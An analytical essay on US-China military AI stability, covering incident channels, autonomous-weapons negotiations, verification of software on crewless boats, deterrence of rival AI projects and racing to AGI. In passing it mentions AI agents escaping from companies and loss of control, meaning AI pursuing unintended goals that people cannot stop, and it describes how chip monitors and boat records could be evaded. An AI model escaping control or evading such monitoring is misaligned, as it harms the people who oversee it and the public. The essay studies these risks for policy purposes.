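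The pledge of human control covers only the final decision. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders retaliation, a human has made the decision and nobody has broken the pledge. War on the Rocks describes the same gap, since AI may influence early warning and the options leaders see even if it never controls a launch.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the American text called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build.

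By late November there was no public sign that the channel worked. On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still saying that the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end of the channel. China's account of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, does not mention the channel. The two sides scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November.

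The published terms do not specify whether the channel covers military systems. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The risks cited by Bessent and the link to trade talks suggest that the channel is mainly civilian. Before the September summit, Bessent gave out-of-control AI agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups as examples of the risks, according to Arab48's *Washington and Beijing open a channel for "super intelligence" incidents* (2026). He leads the dialogue with He Lifeng, the vice premier who also handles trade, and officials prepared the November round within the framework of the trade talks, according to United Daily News' *China-US AI dialogue*.

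Separately from the AI channel, China's foreign ministry said after the September summit that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Officers discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November. (Diário de Notícias' *China and US agree to strengthen military communication* calls this their crisis group's first meeting, but Chinese officials called it the fourth, and the group had met in 2020.) The governments would therefore probably use the military channels for a collision between two crewless boats, and the AI channel for an agent that escaped from a company. It is less clear where they would report a military cyber agent that had done more than intended, or whether they would report it at all.

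### An agreement nobody has published

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from either government contains this agreement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" but does not mention armed forces.

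Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in one interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version could forbid a ship's automatic guns from shooting down a missile, unless switching the guns on counts as involvement. The second would allow a crewless boat to sink another with one missile, which is hardly a major operation but might start an unwanted clash between navies.

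TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what "major" means or how anyone would monitor compliance. The second version is easy to keep, because it is hard to imagine a government letting software launch an invasion. It also requires no change to the targeting systems the United States used against Iran, where officials say people made the final decisions.

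An unwritten understanding still has some value if both leaders tell their officers about it. American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts to confirm Bessent's account, and a refusal would be informative. The Chinese, American and Russian leaders did put their names to a declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and they agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Analysts quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) called the declaration vague. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), three-way nuclear negotiations would be unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

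### The wider talks

A series of summits on responsible military AI has tried to set standards among many countries. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding blueprint. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries reportedly signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The declaration called for human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and careful testing.

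Countries could follow such standards without revealing much, because they can publish how they test weapons but keep the results secret. Outsiders would then have to take the testing on trust. Two rivals could go a little further by agreeing on a test scenario. For example, each could run its own boats through an exercise in which sunlight glints off a nearby ship, and promise not to deploy any boat that opens fire. Neither could verify the other's results, but both would have tested for the same dangerous mistake.

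States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. They voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and cannot bind states. The United States and Russia had voted against a similar resolution the year before.

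At a review conference in Geneva in November, the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity. Members decide by consensus, so a single large military power can still block whatever the experts draft.

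### Should limits be binding?

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable or that target people directly, and that restricts the rest. Supporters of a treaty argue that software will mistake civilians for soldiers, and that it will be unclear who is responsible for the deaths. They can also point out that states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That ban has largely held without inspections, partly because armies did not think they needed such weapons.

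The laser ban is an optimistic precedent, because armies do want autonomous weapons. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines may be a closer one. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and since 2025 five countries that border Russia have left because they want mines for their defence. If Russia ignored a ban on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would face the same pressure to leave.

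The United States, Russia and Israel usually reply that existing law is enough, according to the Russian magazine Profil's *US and China agree not to allow autonomous use of AI in military operations*. They also argue that strict limits would hold back their forces and could not keep up with the technology. The law of war forbids attacks that do not distinguish civilians from soldiers, whatever weapon an army uses. But it doesn't specify how much a commander must understand about a program before trusting it to make that distinction. A treaty could set that requirement.

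Definitions can also weaken a ban on autonomous weapons. An army could avoid a ban by adding a button for an operator, who might press it within seconds and with little thought. China has said it favours a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it defines these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly restrict China.

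Much of this debate is about protecting civilians and bears only indirectly on stability between major powers. A crewless boat could sink a warship on the open sea without harming civilians or directly targeting people. The ICRC's proposals might permit such an attack, even though it could start a war.

### Why software is hard to limit

Nuclear treaties worked by counting weapons. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, in which officials could visit a missile base, choose a missile and count its warheads. A missile base takes time to expand, so a count stays roughly right for a while.

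A count of software could be out of date the next day. If a treaty banned a certain program on crewless boats and a navy had secretly installed it on 5 per cent of its 2,000 boats, inspectors who examined 100 boats chosen at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But the navy could keep the program off its boats until it had passed the inspection, then install it on all 2,000 that night.

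The rival could ask for continuous monitoring, or for hardware that blocks unapproved software. Either would put a foreign device inside a weapon that may be used against the country that designed the device. According to War on the Rocks, states also hesitate to give up any military use of AI because they do not yet know which uses will prove decisive.

Limits on hardware are more practical. States could agree on how many large crewless ships each may have, how many missiles each ship may carry, or where the ships may go. They could check much of this with satellites and patrol aircraft. Such limits would reduce the damage that bad software could do, though they would not control how capable the software is.

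### A rule for crewless boats

The American and Chinese navies already have rules for encounters and a yearly meeting to discuss them. They could add a rule for crewless vessels that relies as far as possible on what the other side can observe. It might have four parts.

| Requirement near the other navy's ships | How the other navy could check | How a navy could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at least 2 km away | Radar and cameras | Blame deliberate approaches on faults |
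| Broadcast a signal that the boat has no crew | Radio receivers | Give a crewed boat the same signal |
| Use targeting radar or jammers only on a person's order | Receivers detect the radar or jamming, but not who ordered it | Let software decide after a short delay |
| Fire only on a person's order | Records, after the event | Falsify the records as the boat makes them |

A minimum distance between vessels gives people time to react. A boat doing 30 knots takes 130 seconds to cover 2 km but only 32 seconds to cover 500 m. In 1972 the Soviet Union wanted fixed distances, but the United States insisted on a vaguer duty to stay well clear, which left more to a captain's judgement. Software lacks that judgement, so a fixed distance is more useful for boats it controls.

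Boats will sometimes break the rule by accident, when an engine fails or someone jams their navigation. Suppose that a careful navy's boats come too close in 1 per cent of encounters and a cheating navy's do so in 20 per cent. If the two sides treat four or more breaches in fifty encounters as evidence of bad faith, they would catch the cheating navy more than 99 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse the careful one about once in 600 times. The yearly meeting is a good place for this count. The count would not help a captain who sees a single boat approaching during a crisis, although a sudden run of breaches after years of good behaviour would be a warning.

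The requirement for a person's order is much harder to check. If a boat starts jamming a fifth of a second after a radar beam touches it, no person gave the order, but a navy could hide this by programming a ten-second delay. Even with this deception, two machines that wait ten seconds before each response would escalate far more slowly than two that react at once, though the captains would still not have time to talk to each other.

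Records could help settle who fired first. After each encounter, a boat's owner would send the other navy a short code calculated from the boat's full record, but keep the record itself. If shots were fired, the owner would hand over the record, and the other navy could recalculate the code. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. The method would not detect a record that the boat's software falsified from the start, and handing over the full record would expose what the boat's sensors can see. A neutral third party could read the record instead, if both navies trusted one.

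A crewed ship could exploit the rule by steering straight at a crewless boat to drive it away. The rule would have to forbid crewed ships from deliberately approaching crewless boats, and the navies would argue about who had approached whom. It should also apply around ships rather than territory, because the United States would reject any rule that seemed to accept Chinese claims in the South China Sea, and China any that seemed to accept American patrols there.

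With those changes the rule is feasible, because it costs each navy little and bans no weapon. It would not stop a planned attack.

### What AI researchers could contribute

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to study whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. They designed a network of about 170 listening posts on land, but their governments then argued for years over inspections. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where small explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The scientists' work helped to show which tests a ban could cover.

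Military AI needs similar work, and AI researchers are among the few people who can do it. They could find out how often a boat's records can be faked, whether an inspector can test a program without learning how to defeat it, and which kinds of misbehaviour can be detected from outside. Much of this requires no secret information, so American and Chinese researchers could in principle do it together, although both governments would watch them closely. AI researchers know little about how navies operate, however, and a test that works in a laboratory may fail at sea.

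Some researchers have refused military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir took on much of the work, and the project continued.

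## Why stability now may matter for more capable AI

AI much more capable than today's could change the balance of power faster than American and Chinese naval officers could agree on a rule for crewless boats, which might take several yearly meetings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Nobody knows whether or when either will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect it within a decade.

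The case for worrying about stability before then has four steps:

1. What a state deploys now shapes what its rivals expect it to do with stronger AI.
2. Those expectations affect whether rivals will slow down, share warnings or accept inspections.
3. More capable AI could shift power faster than earlier technology did.
4. If governments already fear each other when that happens, they are more likely to rush development or to attack.

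### Testing the steps

A state's military AI affects what rivals expect of it, but its speeches and trade rules may affect their expectations more. In 2024 an American commission advised Congress to fund a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Yet the US government has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Chinese analysts have to interpret all of this alongside American drones and targeting software. US restraint in weapons would probably do little to reassure China if everything else suggested that the US was seeking dominance.

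The effect of expectations on cooperation depends on what a state would have to reveal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, examines American cooperation on nuclear safety with China and with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Cooperation on more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides because it could expose secrets. Distrust is therefore likely to prevent inspections of data centres well before it stops governments from warning each other, though China suspended even its military channels in 2022.

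The speed of any shift in power depends largely on how much AI accelerates AI research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's rate. But new ideas would still have to go through procurement and production, and armed forces have often been slow to adopt the AI they already have. A rival could also steal or copy the leading model.

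Fear of a rival's AI is more likely to make a state rush its own development than start a war. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack to stop a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyber attacks might not do enough damage, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. The condition for preventive war in Powell's model also becomes very hard to meet when war would be so destructive. Rushing development does not so obviously risk nuclear war. Even so, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

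### How smaller wars could draw in the major powers

Wars that others start could also worsen relations between the major powers. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe three ways in which such wars could make a great-power war more likely. Major powers could be drawn in on opposite sides. Many small wars could gradually reduce trust between the major powers by spreading disinformation and breaking up alliances. Wars also serve as testing grounds for military AI, as the war in Ukraine has, and each side's successes give the others a reason to develop it faster.

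For the direct route, their model multiplies four quantities:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in opposing great powers × share of those that escalate × share that nobody de-escalates

Suppose five smaller wars begin each year, a fifth draw in opposing great powers, a tenth of those escalate, and diplomats defuse nine out of ten of the escalations. The result is 0.01 great-power wars a year, or one a century. Now suppose AI raises the share that draw in great powers to 30 per cent and the share that escalate to 15 per cent, and diplomats defuse only eight out of ten. The rate rises to 0.045 a year, or about one war every 22 years. The change in diplomacy alone would double the risk, because diplomats would fail two times in ten instead of one.

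No proxy war between the United States and the Soviet Union became a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked and relied on direct communication and having hours to decide. AI could reduce that time and fill the channels with convincing fakes, though it could also help governments verify what is happening.

They judge only the direction of each effect, not its size. They also do not estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes, so they cannot say whether smaller wars matter nearly as much as direct rivalry over Taiwan. They are least sure about the further danger that armies under pressure in smaller wars will deploy AI they cannot reliably control.

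### Threatening to disrupt a rival's AI

If governments come to fear a rival's AI project, they could try to deter it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that each power threaten to disrupt any rival's bid to dominate the others through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Disruption would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyber attacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff of this kind may arise by default, and that the threat of disruption alone might deter countries from provocative projects.

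Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM can therefore work even if nobody can tell who carried out the disruption. It also argues that today's projects are easy to disrupt because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, laboratories have poor security, and chips come from fragile supply chains.

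AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Suppose intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids for dominance but also flag 10 per cent of harmless projects. A government that thinks one in twenty of its rival's large projects is a bid for dominance should put the chance that a flagged project is real at 32 per cent. A government that thinks half of those projects are bids for dominance should put it at 90 per cent. The same intelligence report could therefore justify waiting or attacking, depending on what a government already believed about its rival. That prior belief is the strongest link between stability today and a later crisis over AI.

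A threat to destroy a project may also fail to deter a state from pursuing it. The RAND analyst Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that stops is about as badly off as one that is attacked, since both lose the project. If a project costs $10 billion and success is worth $100 billion, a state that risks losing only the project should continue as long as it has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay for protection, and that rivals could keep escalating. They think even a state determined to continue might choose a slower and less risky method.

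Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat the use of AI systems to design their own successors without human help as especially provocative. David Abecassis, a critic, worries that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford, raises a partly opposite objection. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

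MAIM also becomes more dangerous as laboratories improve their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if cyber attacks and covert interference stop working, only a missile attack is left. A government might fire at the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the right one. Deterrence would probably be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let states train advanced models without huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that deterrence only needs to hold for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

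They also argue that wary states will not agree to inspections unless they have some way to stop a state that cheats, and that threats of disruption provide one. This is reasonable, but such threats could also make inspection less attractive. A state that opens its data centres to inspectors helps its rivals find weaknesses. If it protects them against criminals and spies, its rivals may think it is preparing to break the agreement.

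### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even self-interested states should not race to AGI. They start from the assumptions of those who favour racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a rival's victory would be a disaster, and rivals will race. On this view, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The table shows one state's payoffs, first under the racing view as they describe it and then after their revisions.

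| What happens | Racing view | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

If two powers race to build more capable AI, each may benefit less because haste raises several independent risks, including nuclear war, misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it. A power that races alone may also benefit less, because a lead may not bring dominance. For example, an AI at capability level 30 might defeat a rival's at level 15, but not one at level 29.

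Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in their revised table it still never does worse than restraint, and it does better if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that one state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to race if this state does. With the revised payoffs, restraint is better if it cuts that chance to below 60 per cent. With the racing view's payoffs, the chance has to fall below 27 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since the authors stress the order of the outcomes. Present conduct also matters, because a rival that expects to be dominated is unlikely to respond to restraint.

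Defenders of racing have a good argument that slowing down AI could also slow down safety research, because researchers may need advanced models to study and may be able to use them to find ways to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that show a model is dangerous are also of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping work on it. And technical research alone would not give Chinese and American leaders a reason to trust each other.

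Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, say that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. War or loss of control could be disastrous for the winner as well. They quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials who would rather risk catastrophe than fall behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

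Whether a race is under way is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. They see no public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. A secret Chinese programme might leave few public signs, though, so this evidence is a reason not to assume that China is racing, but it does not prove that it isn't.

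### Guarantees built into chips

States could also try to prove that their AI would not threaten others. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how AI chips might provide the proof. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors the chip's work. This processor could confirm, for example, that nobody had used the chip to train a model above an agreed size, without revealing what the chip had been used for. It could also block forbidden work. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

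Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee would prevent any state from getting too far ahead, for instance by limiting computing power or sharing access to the best models. States could also give each other a way to switch off much of the other's AI computing, which would resemble MAIM without physical destruction. A sovereignty guarantee would allow a state to pull ahead but not to threaten others' independence, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

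No chip could fully guarantee the safety of another country's nuclear weapons. States could limit some known threats by treaty without new chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972. (An American offer to do so again would be hard to believe while the United States is building Golden Dome.) But a promise not to develop threats that nobody has foreseen could require rivals to monitor a country's entire research system. A program that finds missile launchers in satellite images might also need too little computing power to attract attention.

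Limits on computing power have a similar weakness, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. States could also build secret data centres from older chips or tamper with new ones. If inspectors test one chip in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and a 99 per cent chance with 5,000. But a spy might need only one altered chip to copy a powerful model, and the chance of testing that one is 0.1 per cent.

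A country that is behind might refuse even a verifiable sovereignty guarantee, because by the time an unforeseen threat to its deterrent appeared, it could be far weaker and have little left to bargain with. It would therefore prefer to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while the leading country would prefer the narrower sovereignty guarantee. Aarne and Petrie call both ideas relatively radical and speculative. Chips could give rivals better evidence about each other, but the leading country would still have reason to want a lead, and its rival would still have reason to fear it.

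### A decisive lead instead of parity

Some strategists think a large lead would be safer than an even contest. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate rules for everyone from a position of strength. A country that is a year ahead can pause for six months and still be first, which is impossible with a lead of only a month. In one of the models in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous.

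Suppose two evenly matched countries each have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their most advanced AI, because neither dares to pause. The chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent. If one country were far enough ahead to cut its own risk to 5 per cent and keep its rival from building anything as dangerous, the total risk would be 5 per cent. Seeking that lead would then be safer, unless the attempt had a chance of about 15 per cent or more of causing some other catastrophe, such as a war.

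Rendall and colleagues reply that the leading country would have to choose to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. The plan also assumes that China would neither attack before the lead became decisive nor steal the technology. Soviet spies got into the atomic bomb project despite its heavy security. An American monopoly might also give someone in the United States the means to become a dictator.

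History gives this plan mixed support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and no great-power war followed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, rejected it and built its own bomb. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was signed only in 1968, after each superpower had become vulnerable to the other. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue this vulnerability made the treaty possible. A lead may therefore help prevent war for a while, but it is a poor basis for an agreement the other side will accept.

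### If a sudden jump changes everything

A large enough jump in capability could make today's arrangements irrelevant. A rule about targeting radar would not help against an AI that could invent a new weapon, and years of naval meetings would not reassure a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within months. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

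Some arrangements can outlast the technology they were made for. The American and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, for example, later took on cyber crises. If an AI project suddenly alarmed Beijing, a tested channel and officials who already knew each other would save weeks that the governments might not have. Mobile missiles and quiet submarines would still give a country time to think, at least until AI made it possible to defeat them.

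The value of preparing now therefore depends on how fast the jump is. If it takes years, governments can write new rules as they go, while a jump that takes days may make everything they have built irrelevant. Preparation helps most if the jump takes months, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

### A crisis as a spur to cooperation

Calm can make governments complacent. The Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders, and within a year they had agreed to a hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governments often regulate dangerous technology only when they fear an extreme outcome, citing nuclear arms control and the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. Hatz writes that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made even proposals for international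 control look realistic. A frightening incident between two crewless boats, with no deaths, might do more to bring about rules on military AI than another decade of summits.

However, nobody can know in advance that a crisis will stay limited. Suppose a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, and the agreements that follow a peaceful ending cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would take about 21 years of lower risk to make up for the danger of the crisis. President Kennedy later put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, and at one in three it would take about 80 years.

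Crises can teach leaders to arm as well as to cooperate. The Soviet Union responded to its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis by building many more missiles and by accepting a hotline. The two sides could set up the hotline quickly partly because American officials had proposed better communications before the crisis. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed despite the terror of 1945, because each side feared the other more than it feared the bomb.

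The United States and China can also start talking without a disaster. Kritski and Almeida report that officials returned to talks about AI in May 2026, months before the September agreement on a regular dialogue. Fear of what AI might do clearly played a part. Governments that want to make use of a future scare can prepare during calm periods by drafting rules, testing ways to verify compliance and deciding who will take the other side's calls.

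Major powers can also share safety research before a crisis. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with methods for keeping AI under control, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing would be harder if these methods also made the rival's weapons more effective.

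### Stability without freezing the balance of power

Calls for stability can sound like calls to keep the United States ahead. A state can have good reasons to oppose the present distribution of power without wanting a war. If an agreement fixed each country's computing power at its present share, it would make America's lead permanent, and China would have much the same reason to reject it as the Soviet Union had to reject the Baruch Plan. China may also see stability around Taiwan as a way to prevent the unification it wants.

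Governments can try to preserve their ability to adjust peacefully as the distribution of power changes. In an example based on Powell's model, a sudden rise in one state's power led to war, but a gradual rise did not, because the two sides could keep revising their terms. Such revision requires time, communication channels that stay open during a dispute, and weapons that can survive a first strike, so that neither side has to settle every issue at once.

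Britain and the United States managed such a change around 1900. As American power grew, Britain accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border with British Guiana and gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. This case was unusually easy because Britain had other rivals and did not expect the United States to threaten its survival. China and the United States lack that confidence in each other, so the terms of any agreement matter more.

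An AI agreement could include dates on which both sides must renegotiate its limits. If a cap on computing power expired after two years, a rising state would have less reason to break it than if it were permanent. But the other state would be protected for only two years, and might have less bargaining power when the cap came up for renewal.
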